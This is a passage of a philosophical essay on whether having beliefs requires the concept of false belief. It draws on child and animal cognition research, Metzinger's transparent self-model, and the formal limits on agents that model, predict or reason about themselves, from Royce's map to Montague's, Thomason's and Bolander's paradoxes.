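Roskies presents a dilemma for the robust reading. Two- and three-year-olds talk about what they want and think, for instance that a ball is under the bed. Most psychologists hold that children don't understand false belief until about four. If so, these younger children have beliefs without the robust concept, and the second premise is false. If nonverbal tests show that infants have the concept, the premise about language is false instead.

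The weaker form of the intermediate reading requires a creature with beliefs to attribute some mental states to others, and the stronger form requires it to attribute beliefs. Subordinate chimpanzees approach food that a dominant animal cannot see, which suggests that a creature can meet the weaker requirement without language. Roskies finds no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs as such, but holds that Davidson has to show that a creature must do so to have beliefs.

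Roskies also objects that a creature would have to be able to have beliefs before it could have beliefs about them. Davidson would deny that either ability comes first, because he thinks beliefs and the other attitudes "come only as a matched set". His position is consistent, but it makes it hard to describe how a child gradually comes to have beliefs, and Davidson admits that we have no vocabulary for the early stages.

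Roskies relies on an experiment by Karen Wynn for the deflationary reading. Five-month-old infants saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. According to Roskies, an infant could do this by comparing a mental image with the scene and trusting the scene over the image, and we might then say that it has the distinction between belief and reality.

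This is evidence against the premise about language, Roskies's main target, but not against the second premise. In a note, Roskies allows that propositional thought may require a weak ability to attribute mental states. But the heating controller also compares an expectation with an input and relies on the input. If doing this is enough to have the concept of belief, perhaps every believer has the concept, but having it no longer involves any idea of being wrong. Davidson would presumably say that Wynn's infants were only startled, and looking times cannot show otherwise.

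### Children and false beliefs

The standard test of the robust concept comes from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983). A child hears about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it. The experimenter then asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. A child who points to where it is now gets the answer wrong. Wimmer and Perner used two such stories. None of the children aged three to four got both right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Even passing the test may not show a full grasp of belief, because children of four and five make systematic errors on versions in which the character's belief is true. Some researchers therefore think children do not really understand belief until after the age of six.

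In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington tested whether children could recognize their own false beliefs, as the man with the coin has to, rather than someone else's, like Maxi's. Children saw a closed sweet box, said that it contained sweets, and then found pencils inside. When asked what they had thought was in the box before it was opened, many three-year-olds said pencils. They had changed their minds in response to evidence, but didn't report that they had been wrong. Some may have misunderstood the question, but taken at face value, the result is a direct counterexample to Davidson's claim that believers must be able to recognize their own errors.

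Nonverbal tests seemed for a time to show that much younger children understand false beliefs. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person's search didn't fit her false belief about where an object was. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra tested where 25-month-olds look before a person acts. The infants first learned that an agent would reach for a ball through whichever of two windows was above the box containing it. When the agent then had a false belief about where the ball was, most of the 20 infants, ten in each of two conditions, looked to the window that fitted that belief.

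Later studies have not supported this result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to replicate it with 48 children aged two to three, and failed again in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, published in 2021, also failed, and found that the children didn't reliably anticipate the agent's action even when the agent had no false belief. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first to the place that matched the actor's false belief, not significantly different from chance. These failures may mean the test is bad rather than that infants lack the ability.

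Looking times are also hard to interpret. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of work by ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies across many laboratories. They point out that a longer look may express surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely distinguish between these. This weakens both Roskies's evidence from Wynn's experiment and the evidence about false belief.

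The failed replications help Davidson's claim that the concept of belief depends on language, because they remove some of the evidence that infants have the robust concept before they can talk. But they make the other half of Roskies's dilemma worse for him. If children under four lack the robust concept, then children who talk about balls and beds have beliefs without it. Davidson can't easily deny that these children have beliefs, because he holds that linguistic communication is enough to show a grasp of the contrast between belief and fact. He would have to say that they grasp it in some weaker way that the Maxi story doesn't test.

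### Animals that decline a test

Animals can't say that they are unsure, so experimenters give them a way to avoid answering. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), monkeys saw a series of images and were then tested on the order of two of them. They had to take the test on a third of trials, and on the rest they could decline it for a small but certain reward. They declined most often when few images had separated the two, which was when the test was hardest. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

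Declining at random would not produce this difference. Suppose half of the tests are easy, with 90% accuracy, and half are hard, with 60%. A monkey that must take every test gets 75% right. If it declines half of the hard tests and none of the easy ones, it gets 80% of the rest right. To do this, it needs some internal signal that tends to be weaker when its memory is poor, and a tendency to decline when the signal is weak.

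Researchers still dispute whether an animal that declines a test knows that it is uncertain. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Simple learned associations don't fully explain the results, since monkeys can transfer the skill to new tasks and still show it when feedback is delayed. But an animal may also decline because the test feels risky or makes it anxious. Perner objects that being uncertain is different from knowing that one is uncertain, and that behaviour can rarely tell them apart.

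Knowing that one is uncertain does not require the idea of a false belief. An animal that declines to answer has noticed that it lacks an answer, not that an answer it already has may be wrong. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with someone who believes that it is sunny and then sees the dog come in soaking wet. The wet dog is a reason to doubt the belief, so the sensible response is to look out of the window again.

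In one study, apes and children chose the larger of two rewards in boxes with windows. The researchers then turned the boxes to show a second view, through lenses that could make the rewards look larger or smaller. When the new view contradicted their first choice, apes and five-year-olds looked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, a partner contradicted the participant's choice. Even three-year-olds then tended to check again, whereas the apes ignored the disagreement. So the apes could respond to conflicting evidence without language. The children's sensitivity to disagreement fits Davidson's idea that we learn the difference between belief and truth from other people, but it doesn't show that having beliefs depends on learning that difference.

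In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees weak evidence that food was in one box, such as a rattling sound, and strong evidence that it was in another, such as a view through glass. The animals kept their first choice when the evidence against it was weaker, and changed it when that evidence was stronger. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees explicitly represented and weighed the evidence. These choices alone don't show that, because an animal that only updated its credences about the boxes would make the same ones. Suppose the animal starts with even odds, seeing the food multiplies the odds on one box by 20, and hearing a rattle multiplies the odds on the other by 4. The odds end at 5 to 1 for the box where the animal saw food, whichever evidence came first.

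### Learning that a source is unreliable

Some cases fall between correcting an expectation and thinking "I was wrong". Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, describe someone who believes there are tomatoes in the pantry, finds none, and replaces the belief with its opposite. A case closer to a fallible self-model is someone who asks a stranger the way to the post office and then learns that the stranger is a habitual liar. This person still doesn't know where the post office is, but now has a reason to distrust the evidence behind their belief.

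Melis and Blakey argue that a child can begin to have such thoughts without having thoughts about beliefs. Suppose a colleague called Sam keeps promising to attend meetings and doesn't turn up. Each absence corrects one expectation about Sam. Because the mistaken expectations all came from Sam's promises, the learner can conclude that he is unreliable and suspend judgment the next time he makes one. Melis and Blakey concede that a full grasp of unreliable evidence does require thoughts about thoughts, since evidence is always evidence for believing something. But they think a partial grasp comes first and develops from ordinary corrections. On this account, a creature can have beliefs and revise them rationally before it has the idea of a mistaken belief, which reverses the order that Davidson's second premise suggests.

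So far, the experimental support is mixed. Melis and Blakey cite a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. The children identified the inaccurate adult more often than chance would predict, and many later preferred the accurate adult's name for a new object. But as Melis and Blakey acknowledge, the children may only have formed a bad association with the inaccurate adult. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025) looked for the same ability in two-year-olds, dogs and pigs. One person always indicated the correct location of a reward, and another did so only half the time. When both then used a new signal, neither the children nor the animals selectively distrusted the unreliable person. These subjects could presumably correct a single false expectation, but they showed no sign of having learned which source to doubt.

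### Metzinger's transparent self-model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that a creature can have a rich model of itself without seeing it as a model. In *Being No One* (2003), he calls a conscious representation transparent if the system that has it cannot recognize it as a representation by attending to it. The system can attend to the content but not to the earlier processing that produced it, much as a person looking through a clean window sees the garden and not the glass. Someone looking at a table therefore feels in direct contact with a table, not with the brain's model of one.

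Metzinger applies the same idea to the self. The brain maintains a model of the body, its feelings and its current activity, and most of that model is transparent, so people experience its content as themselves. Metzinger holds that this produces the sense of being a self. A transparent model can still guide action well, because a person catching a ball needs to know where their hand is but doesn't need to know that the brain is estimating its position.

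The rubber-hand illusion shows that a self-model can be wrong without appearing to be a model. An experimenter hides a person's hand, then strokes it and a visible rubber hand at the same time. Many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and the feeling can persist even though they know the hand is rubber. A person can therefore know that their self-model is mistaken while it remains transparent, because transparency only means that the experience itself doesn't reveal the mistake.

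Metzinger's account doesn't directly contradict Davidson's, because adults also have what Metzinger calls opaque representations, which they experience as representations. In a lucid dream, for example, the dreamer knows it is a dream, and people often experience their own thoughts as possibly wrong. Davidson could accept that perception is transparent, meaning that it isn't experienced as representation, and still insist that believers need the concept of belief. The two views conflict over a creature whose self-model is entirely transparent. On Metzinger's account, such a creature could know where its body is and act on that knowledge without any idea that its model might be wrong. Davidson would have to say that it has no beliefs. Metzinger's theory gives a coherent account of how such creatures could act well, though it doesn't prove that they exist.

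### Which "must" survives

Davidson's conclusion is the strongest reading of "must". It becomes true if we reserve the word "belief" for states that their owner could recognize as mistaken, but infants, apes and perhaps some three-year-olds would still have other states that they correct in response to evidence and use to choose what to do. Refusing to call those states beliefs doesn't show that these creatures need anything more to act well.

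Having beliefs does require something weaker than the idea of being wrong. A believer must be open to correction, because a state that no evidence could change would not be a belief. This requirement concerns how beliefs change rather than what the believer represents, so a creature can meet it without a self-model. The idea of being wrong is necessary for particular thoughts, such as "I was wrong about the coin". An agent needs such thoughts for some tasks, such as leaving itself a note to correct a mistake it expects to make tomorrow, but not for others, such as noticing that a pocket is empty.

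## Whether a model can contain itself

To think "I was wrong about the coin", a person has to represent their model of the world inside that same model. There are three reasons to doubt that any model can do this accurately. A model that contains itself seems to need a copy of the copy, and so on forever. It also seems to need more memory than it has. Finally, a prediction can change what happens, so that it turns out wrong. These are real difficulties, but they mostly count against a perfect self-model, and a rough one may still be possible.

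### A map of England on English ground

The American philosopher Josiah Royce (1899), in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, imagined levelling a patch of England and drawing on it a perfect map of the country, showing every natural and artificial marking on the country's surface. The map is one of those markings, so it must contain a picture of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end. Royce pointed out that an observer who found a last map, with no map inside it, would know that the map-maker had failed.

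Suppose England is 500 km long and the scale is 1:1000. The map is 500 m long, its picture of itself is 0.5 m long, and the next two pictures are 0.5 mm and 0.0005 mm long. The one after that would be only a few atoms across, so a real map-maker would soon have to stop. Royce accepted that nobody could build such a map, and that it would require space that can be divided without limit.

The maps shrink toward a single point. Suppose a straight line 500 km long crosses the country, and the map's picture of this line lies along the line itself, between 200 and 200.5 km from the western end. A place x km from that end then appears on the map at 200 + x/1000. The eastern end, at 500, appears at 200.5. The ground at 200.5 appears at 200.2005, and the ground at 200.2005 appears at 200.2002005. These positions approach 200.2002002…, which solves x = 200 + x/1000. There, the mark on the map lies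 exactly over the place it stands for. This is a fixed point, a value that a process returns unchanged.

There can be only one such point. If there were two, they would be as far apart on the map as on the ground, but the map shrinks every distance a thousandfold. Mathematicians call a rule that shrinks every distance by at least some fixed factor a contraction mapping. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction of a region like this into itself has exactly one fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly leads there from any starting place.

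Royce pointed out that a single instruction, to draw an exact map of England within England, implies an endless series of maps. He connected this with Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite system as one whose members can be paired one to one with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because each number n pairs with the even number 2n, whereas ten coins cannot be paired with nine of them. Dedekind argued that his own realm of thoughts was infinite too, since for every thought there is the further thought that he can think about it. Royce concluded that a self, in its "complete expression", must be a system of this kind, though he allowed that our mental life from moment to moment is not. It follows from Dedekind's definition that a finite agent cannot contain an exact, part-for-part image of itself in just a part of itself.

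Alfred Korzybski, the Polish engineer who founded general semantics, a school of thought about language, took Royce's map more literally. In a 1931 lecture, he stated his well-known principle that a map is not the territory, and added that an ideal map would contain a map of the map, and so on endlessly. He called this "self-reflexiveness" and compared it to using language to talk about language. The essay *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* argues that these ideas conflict. Royce's map has to contain itself only because it is right in every detail, but Korzybski held that real maps are useful because they share the territory's structure, and they can do that without getting every detail right.

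The objection also answers the regress. A town map on a public board can mark its own position with "You are here" without including a smaller copy of itself. Minsky likewise argued that a machine can have a model of itself without any logical problem, because the inner model could be much simpler than the machine, and the model inside that one could be empty. Even a map-maker who wants to represent every level can write "here lies this map, at 1:1000" at the map's position. A reader can work out the size and place of any map in the series from that label, so nobody has to draw them.

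None of this yet allows the map to represent its own mistake. Suppose the map-maker forgets a village. If the map shows itself faithfully, it shows an England without the village, containing a map without the village. The two agree, so the mistake is invisible. To show the mistake, the map would have to include the village in England but leave it off the inner map. But then the map itself would include the village, so its picture of itself would be false. A single map can therefore show last year's map as wrong about the village, but it can't correctly show itself as wrong about it. An agent that spreads its credence over several maps has more options.

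### What fits inside an agent

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a self-model complete in every detail would be as big as the agent. For example, an agent with 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2^1000 states. If it uses 900 of those bits for a self-model, the self-model can take only 2^900 forms, so many different states of the agent must share the same self-model. No agent can use just part of its memory to keep an exact record of the whole, whatever the memory contains.

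One reply is that a description can be shorter than the thing it describes, as when a few words describe a memory filled with a million zeros. But this works only for orderly contents, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand bit strings of a given length can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string. A memory full of old camera readings probably can't be compressed to a negligible size.

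A better reply is that an agent seldom needs its exact state. For many purposes it can use its program, or a possibly much shorter program that behaves the same way. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but still be able to work out the consequences only very approximately.

It may seem that even a program can't contain its own text, because the text would have to include the text. Programmers have long known how to get round this. Here is an instruction in English that works the same way:

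> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be worded so that anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. The same words appear in it twice, once as a command and once as the text the command acts on. A self-printing program does the same, storing one half of itself and computing the other half.

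Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, extends the trick to any computation. For any computable procedure f that accepts the text of a program and an input y, the theorem guarantees a program e that returns f(e, y) on every y, as if it had been given its own text. A programmer can build e from two parts, A and B. Part A passes the text of B to B. Part B uses that text to reconstruct A, which is the program that passes exactly this text, and puts A in front of B to get the full text of e. It then runs f on that text and y. With a suitable f, e can count its own lines or search its own code for errors.

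Minsky used the example of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory. One can build a Turing machine that prints a complete description of itself and also performs any other computation, so the description need not use up the whole machine. If the machine includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs from their text, it can also calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

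### Storing a program and running it

An agent can therefore store its own program, but Minsky noted that a machine can't analyse exactly what it is doing at each step as it runs. The analysis would itself need analysing, so the machine would never get past the first step. It can still record an earlier state and examine that in full, if it has enough memory.

A program that always starts by simulating its own complete response to its present situation runs into a similar problem. The simulated program also starts by simulating itself, so the simulation never ends. If the whole run took T steps, it would have to include a simulation of all T steps plus at least one more step, which is impossible. The parcel robot can avoid this problem by simulating a shorter decision process. With a minute to plan, it can simulate what it would decide if it had only a second.

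A commenter on *World-models containing self-models* described a version of the problem for agents that learn. Suppose an agent considers every hypothesis of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps. There are about 2^l hypotheses, so the agent needs about 2^l × t steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is more than a billion steps, while each hypothesis gets at most a thousand. A hypothesis that tried to simulate the agent step by step would run out of time almost at once. Increasing t doesn't help, because the agent's own running time increases in proportion. The main obstacle is running time rather than length, since a program that tries every hypothesis can be short.

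The argument does not rule out shortcuts. The hypothesis "The robot takes the long way round after a red reading" needs only a few steps to apply. The post's author thought an agent's hypothesis class should include even detailed hypotheses about the agent itself, but evaluating those requires some way to reason about big computations with few resources. This involves what Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty because it assumes that an agent knows all those consequences from the start.

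Unlimited computing power alone does not remove the gap. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that is "lower semicomputable", which roughly means that a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. If its environment contains another AIXI, the true environment may lie outside its hypothesis class, in which case theorems that assume otherwise do not apply. Like the small agent, AIXI is more powerful than any one of its hypotheses because it runs all of them. A device called a reflective oracle closes this gap for idealized agents.

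The argument that self-modeling takes too many resources is strong against exact self-simulation but much weaker against the self-model the robot needed at the bridge. That model had to predict that, after a restore from the old backup, the robot's map would mark the bridge as open. This prediction takes a line of text and almost no computing.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far, the thing being mapped hasn't changed in response to the map. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who wants to map the final route of a road under construction, but the builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route. The map will be wrong whatever it shows, and more detail or a faster computer wouldn't help.

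Economists had met this problem by 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast changes the activity it is about (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Two papers from 1954 answered him, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices, the other by Herbert Simon on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. Both papers showed that a forecaster can account for the effect of a public prediction and still be right.

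Suppose a radio station announces the probability p that the ring road will jam. The higher p is, the more drivers stay away, and the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.6p. If the station announces 0.9, the chance falls to 0.36, but if it then announces 0.36, the chance rises to 0.684. The announcement is correct only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.5625.

A self-consistent forecast exists for any continuous response, meaning one without jumps. Let R(p) be the probability that results from announcing p. The difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Because it changes continuously, it must equal zero for some p, and announcing that p makes the forecast self-consistent. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of many quantities at once.

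A forecaster may fail to find a self-consistent forecast even when one exists. If the station announces each day the frequency of jams that resulted from its last announcement, its forecasts go from 0.9 to 0.36, 0.684, 0.49 and 0.61, approaching 0.5625. Each error is 0.6 times as large as the one before, so this is a contraction, like the map of England. But if drivers responded more strongly, and the chance of a jam were 1 − p, a station that started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although 0.5 is self-consistent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar theorem for machine-learning models retrained on data that their own predictions have influenced. Retraining converges if the influence is weak enough.

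To calculate the answer directly, a station has to know R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses how much that involves, including knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If drivers respond half as strongly as the station thinks, the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.3p. The forecast of 0.5625 then leads to a chance of about 0.73, and the station should have announced about 0.69.

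The mathematical assumptions have also drawn criticism. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* sets out to refute Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. The theorem requires a continuous response, but drivers and voters come in whole numbers, so their response is never strictly continuous. If they switch one at a time, some forecast will still be almost exactly right, but if thousands switch at the same threshold, there may be no forecast that is even close.

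An agent that predicts its own action, and takes the prediction into account when it acts, plays the role of both the radio station and the drivers. It may know R better than any radio station could, since R is part of its own program. But its program may not respond smoothly to the prediction.

### The contrarian

Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, presents a well-known example by the statistician Philip Dawid in which an event happens if and only if its announced probability is below one half. No forecast is self-consistent, and every forecast misses by at least one half. An outsider who knew the forecaster's method could still predict every outcome perfectly, as long as the outsider didn't reveal the predictions.

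Randomness can help on either side. If the contrarian tosses a fair coin whenever the forecast is exactly one half, that forecast becomes self-consistent. Game theory treats rock-paper-scissors similarly, by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3.

The forecaster can also randomize. A forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) prove that a randomizing forecaster can be calibrated whatever sequence of outcomes Nature produces, even if Nature responds to past forecasts. The proof treats forecasting as a game. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy in advance, it could be nearly calibrated by announcing the true probabilities, suitably rounded. The minimax theorem then implies that one randomized method works against all of Nature's strategies.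 The proof requires Nature to choose today's outcome without seeing today's random draw, so it does not cover Dawid's contrarian, who sees the draw.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) also covers that case. Its forecaster can pass a chosen set of calibration tests even if outcomes jump in response to the announced forecast, but in the cases Perdomo works out, the tests must vary continuously with the forecast. Against the contrarian, the forecaster could announce 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability. The event always follows 0.499 and never follows 0.501, so it happens half the time when the forecast is about one half. A test too coarse to distinguish the two numbers detects no error, but anyone who does distinguish them can see that each forecast was as bad as a coin toss.

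Calibration can be a poor guide even without a contrarian. Suppose a newspaper announces the probability p that a bank will fail, and frightened customers make the true probability 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are self-consistent, so all three are perfectly calibrated. Forecasts of 0 or 1 are right every time, but a forecast of 0.5 doesn't help predict whether any particular bank will fail. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

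When several forecasts would each come true if made, the forecaster's choice among them also decides what happens. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers forecasters that are scored for accuracy. If such a forecaster takes its own influence into account, it may pick the self-consistent forecast with the best score. In the bank example, a forecast of certain failure scores exactly as well as a forecast of certain survival. The same paper discusses training the forecaster to treat the outcome as given each time it revises its forecast. The forecaster still ends at a self-consistent forecast, but which one it reaches depends on where it starts. The newspaper's forecasts would fall towards 0 if they started at 0.4 and climb towards 1 if they started at 0.6.

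Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide a mistake from the agent that makes it. In another of Vovk's examples, a decision maker chooses 0 or 1 each day, and the outcome always matches his choice. He loses 1 if both are 0, nothing if both are 1, and 2 if they differ. He believes that the outcome is always 0, so he chooses 0 and loses 1 every day. All his predictions come true, and he never finds out that choosing 1 would have avoided the loss. His model is wrong only about what would happen if he chose 1, and he has no reason to try that unless he suspects that the model might be wrong.

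### Popper, MacKay and Wolpert on self-prediction

Several authors have tried to prove that no agent can predict itself completely. In "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in a world governed by classical mechanics, a predicting machine could not predict all of its own future states. Working out a prediction takes time, and writing it down changes the machine, so a complete account of the machine's state is always out of date. Popper later made a related argument about knowledge, that a scientist cannot predict today exactly what she will discover tomorrow, because she would then have discovered it today.

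Popper's argument assumes that the machine predicts by explicit calculation, that it must finish the calculation before the event, and that it must be able to answer every question about itself to any required precision. Without the last assumption, much less follows. For example, the parcel robot can predict at nine that it will be at its charging dock at noon, and writing down the prediction will not make it false.

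Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, made a subtler argument in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960). Suppose a person's brain is entirely deterministic, and an observer has worked out what its state will be this evening. If the person believes the prediction, her brain changes, and the prediction may no longer be correct. The observer could allow for this and find a prediction that would be correct if she believed it, like the radio station's 0.5625. But if she doesn't believe that prediction, it may well be false, and she is right not to believe it. MacKay concluded that she is not unconditionally obliged to believe any complete prediction of her brain, although the observer can be right about her in private.

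MacKay's argument assumes that every change of belief involves a change in the brain, and that the prediction covers the parts of the brain that change. It therefore doesn't apply to a prediction about something the person's belief wouldn't affect, such as whether she will sneeze in the next second.

In "Physical Limits of Inference" (2008), the physicist David Wolpert assumed almost nothing about how a predictor works. He considered any device that is part of the universe, can be set up to address a question, and then answers yes or no. Every such device, even one with unlimited memory and speed, has some question it can't answer correctly. The simplest is whether its answer to this very question will be "no". Answering "yes" is wrong because the device didn't answer "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it did. Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both be able to predict each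 other's answers if each can be set up independently of the other.

Wolpert's result is the most general of the three and therefore gives the least practical guidance. It guarantees that each device gets at least one question wrong, but a device could still be right about everything its owner wants to know. The result also assumes that the device must answer yes or no, so it doesn't rule out a device that reports it is unsure.

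*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) addresses how long an agent's predictions will stay accurate, a question closer to the fallible self-model. The agent has a predictor and a consistent reasoning system, and it operates in deterministic environments where small errors grow exponentially. The paper's main proposition is that the reasoning system can't compute, for arbitrary environments of this kind, the longest time over which the predictor stays within a given error. To do so, it would have to decide for every length of time whether the predictor stays within that error from every starting state.

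This rules out a general method, but many particular cases are still easy. If an agent knows that its errors start at 1 mm and double every minute, and it can tolerate errors of up to 100 mm, it can work out that its predictions will be good enough for between six and seven minutes. It can't count on having such a rule for every world it might be in, so sometimes it will have to estimate how far to trust its predictions, and that estimate may be wrong too.

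## Agents that reason by proof about themselves

To estimate how far to trust its own predictions, an agent has to reason about its own beliefs. In one long-standing design, the agent stores its beliefs as sentences in a formal language and draws conclusions from them by proof. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) describes a robot that stacks blocks and stores sentences about which block is on which. Someone adds a striped block that none of these sentences mention, then asks the robot to put it on the dotted block. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but first it must notice that it doesn't know, so it needs sentences about its own knowledge. Once it can form those, it can also form a sentence that refers to itself, and a few plausible principles then lead to a contradiction.

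### Principles that no agent can satisfy together

Kφ means "the robot knows φ", where φ is any sentence. K is a predicate, like "is long", and applies to the name of a sentence. The table lists seven principles for K. Each of the last three columns marks a set of principles that no consistent agent can satisfy, and is headed by the name of the person who proved this: Richard Montague in 1963, Richmond Thomason in 1980, and Bolander in 2003.

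| Principle | In symbols | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: whatever the robot knows is true | Kφ → φ | yes | | |
| Self-trust: the robot knows, of each sentence, that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true | K(Kφ → φ) | yes | yes | |
| Arithmetic: the robot knows every theorem of basic arithmetic | Kφ for each theorem φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Closure: the robot knows what follows from what it knows | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | yes | yes | yes |
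| Consistency: the robot never knows both a sentence and its negation | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection: if the robot knows something, it knows that it does | Kφ → KKφ | | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection: if the robot doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | | | yes |

The truth principle suits knowledge but not belief, since beliefs can be false. In the other principles, K can mean either "knows" or "believes".

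A robot that knows arithmetic can reason about sentences, because numbers can serve as names for them. The diagonalization lemma, which uses a trick similar to the one behind self-printing programs, then guarantees that some sentence N is provably equivalent to "The robot does not know N".

Montague derives the contradiction as follows. If the robot knows N, then N is true by the truth principle, so the robot doesn't know N. Assuming that the robot knows N therefore leads to a contradiction, so the robot doesn't know N. This is what N states, so the argument has proved N. The robot can follow the same argument, because it knows the truth principle by self-trust and can draw the conclusion by closure. So the robot both knows N and doesn't know N.

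Thomason's version is about belief. The robot reasons that if it believes N, then N is true, which means it doesn't believe N. From this contradiction, it concludes that it doesn't believe N. Since that conclusion is equivalent to N, it believes N. By positive introspection, it then believes that it believes N. But it also believes that it doesn't, which violates consistency.

An agent with a fallible self-model represents some of its beliefs as possibly false, so it would not accept self-trust for every sentence. Bolander's theorem shows that giving up self-trust isn't enough to avoid contradiction, which weakens the argument that Thomason's theorem might seem to provide for such a model. Suppose again that the robot believes N. By arithmetic and closure, it believes that it doesn't believe N, and by positive introspection it believes that it does. That violates consistency, so it doesn't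 believe N. By negative introspection, it then believes that it doesn't believe N, and so it believes N, which is a contradiction. An agent that satisfies the other three principles therefore can't be perfectly informed about its own beliefs, even if it makes no claim to be right about the world.

Bolander's striped block shows that the trouble with N can also arise by accident, from a sentence that looks less contrived. Suppose the robot knows the sentence "I know nothing about the striped block". If "about" means that a sentence mentions the block, this sentence is about the striped block. By the truth principle, the robot then doesn't know it, which contradicts the supposition. A careful definition of "about" removes this contradiction, but the designer has to notice the problem first.

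### What a planner needs to say about its knowledge

Sentences like these are useful to a planner. Robert Moore's *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (1985) points out that an agent without complete knowledge must also check whether it has the information its plan requires and work out how to get what it lacks.

Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, extended this work to plans that include asking someone else. On Morgenstern's account, an agent needs to know a recipe for an act, unless it is one of the agent's basic acts, and must be able to identify the things the recipe mentions. Suppose the parcel robot has to open a store with a combination lock. "Dial the combination" is a correct recipe, but the robot can't carry it out without knowing the digits. If it knows that the porter knows them, it can plan to ask him and then dial whatever he tells it,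 and this plan is sound even though the robot doesn't yet know which digits it will dial.

The robot may know even less, perhaps only that the porter knows something about this lock that the robot doesn't. To state this, the robot has to generalize over sentences it can't produce. Treating knowledge as a predicate of sentences makes that easy, but it also allows N.

### Ways out and what they cost

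The most popular remedy is to make K an operator instead of a predicate. An operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, and doesn't need a name for it. The robot can still represent that it doesn't know that the striped block is on the white one, or even that it knows it doesn't know this. But it can't state that some of its beliefs are false, that the porter knows more about locks than it does, or that it must know something about an object before it can move it. So it could model itself as fallible only one belief at a time ("I believe that the door is shut, and it may be open").

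The computer scientist Donald Perlis argues in *Languages with Self Reference II* that logics with a belief operator avoid the contradictions because they offer fewer means of self-reference, not because of the operator itself. If a designer adds the missing means so that the planner can express more, the contradictions return.

Levels of language keep the predicate but limit which sentences it can apply to. The method comes from Alfred Tarski's treatment of truth. Sentences about blocks and doors belong to level 0, sentences about the robot's level-0 beliefs belong to level 1, and so on. Konolige (1980), in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, uses two such languages, one for an agent's beliefs and another for describing them. No level can contain N, because a sentence can only be about beliefs at lower levels.

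For a fallible self-model, levels are a better trade-off than an operator. The robot can believe at level 1 that some of its level-0 beliefs are false, and this covers every mistake about the building. It can't state that it may be wrong at every level, including the level of that statement. Levels also work poorly for conversation. If the robot thinks that some of the dispatcher's beliefs about it are wrong, and the dispatcher thinks the same of the robot's beliefs about him, each belief has to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

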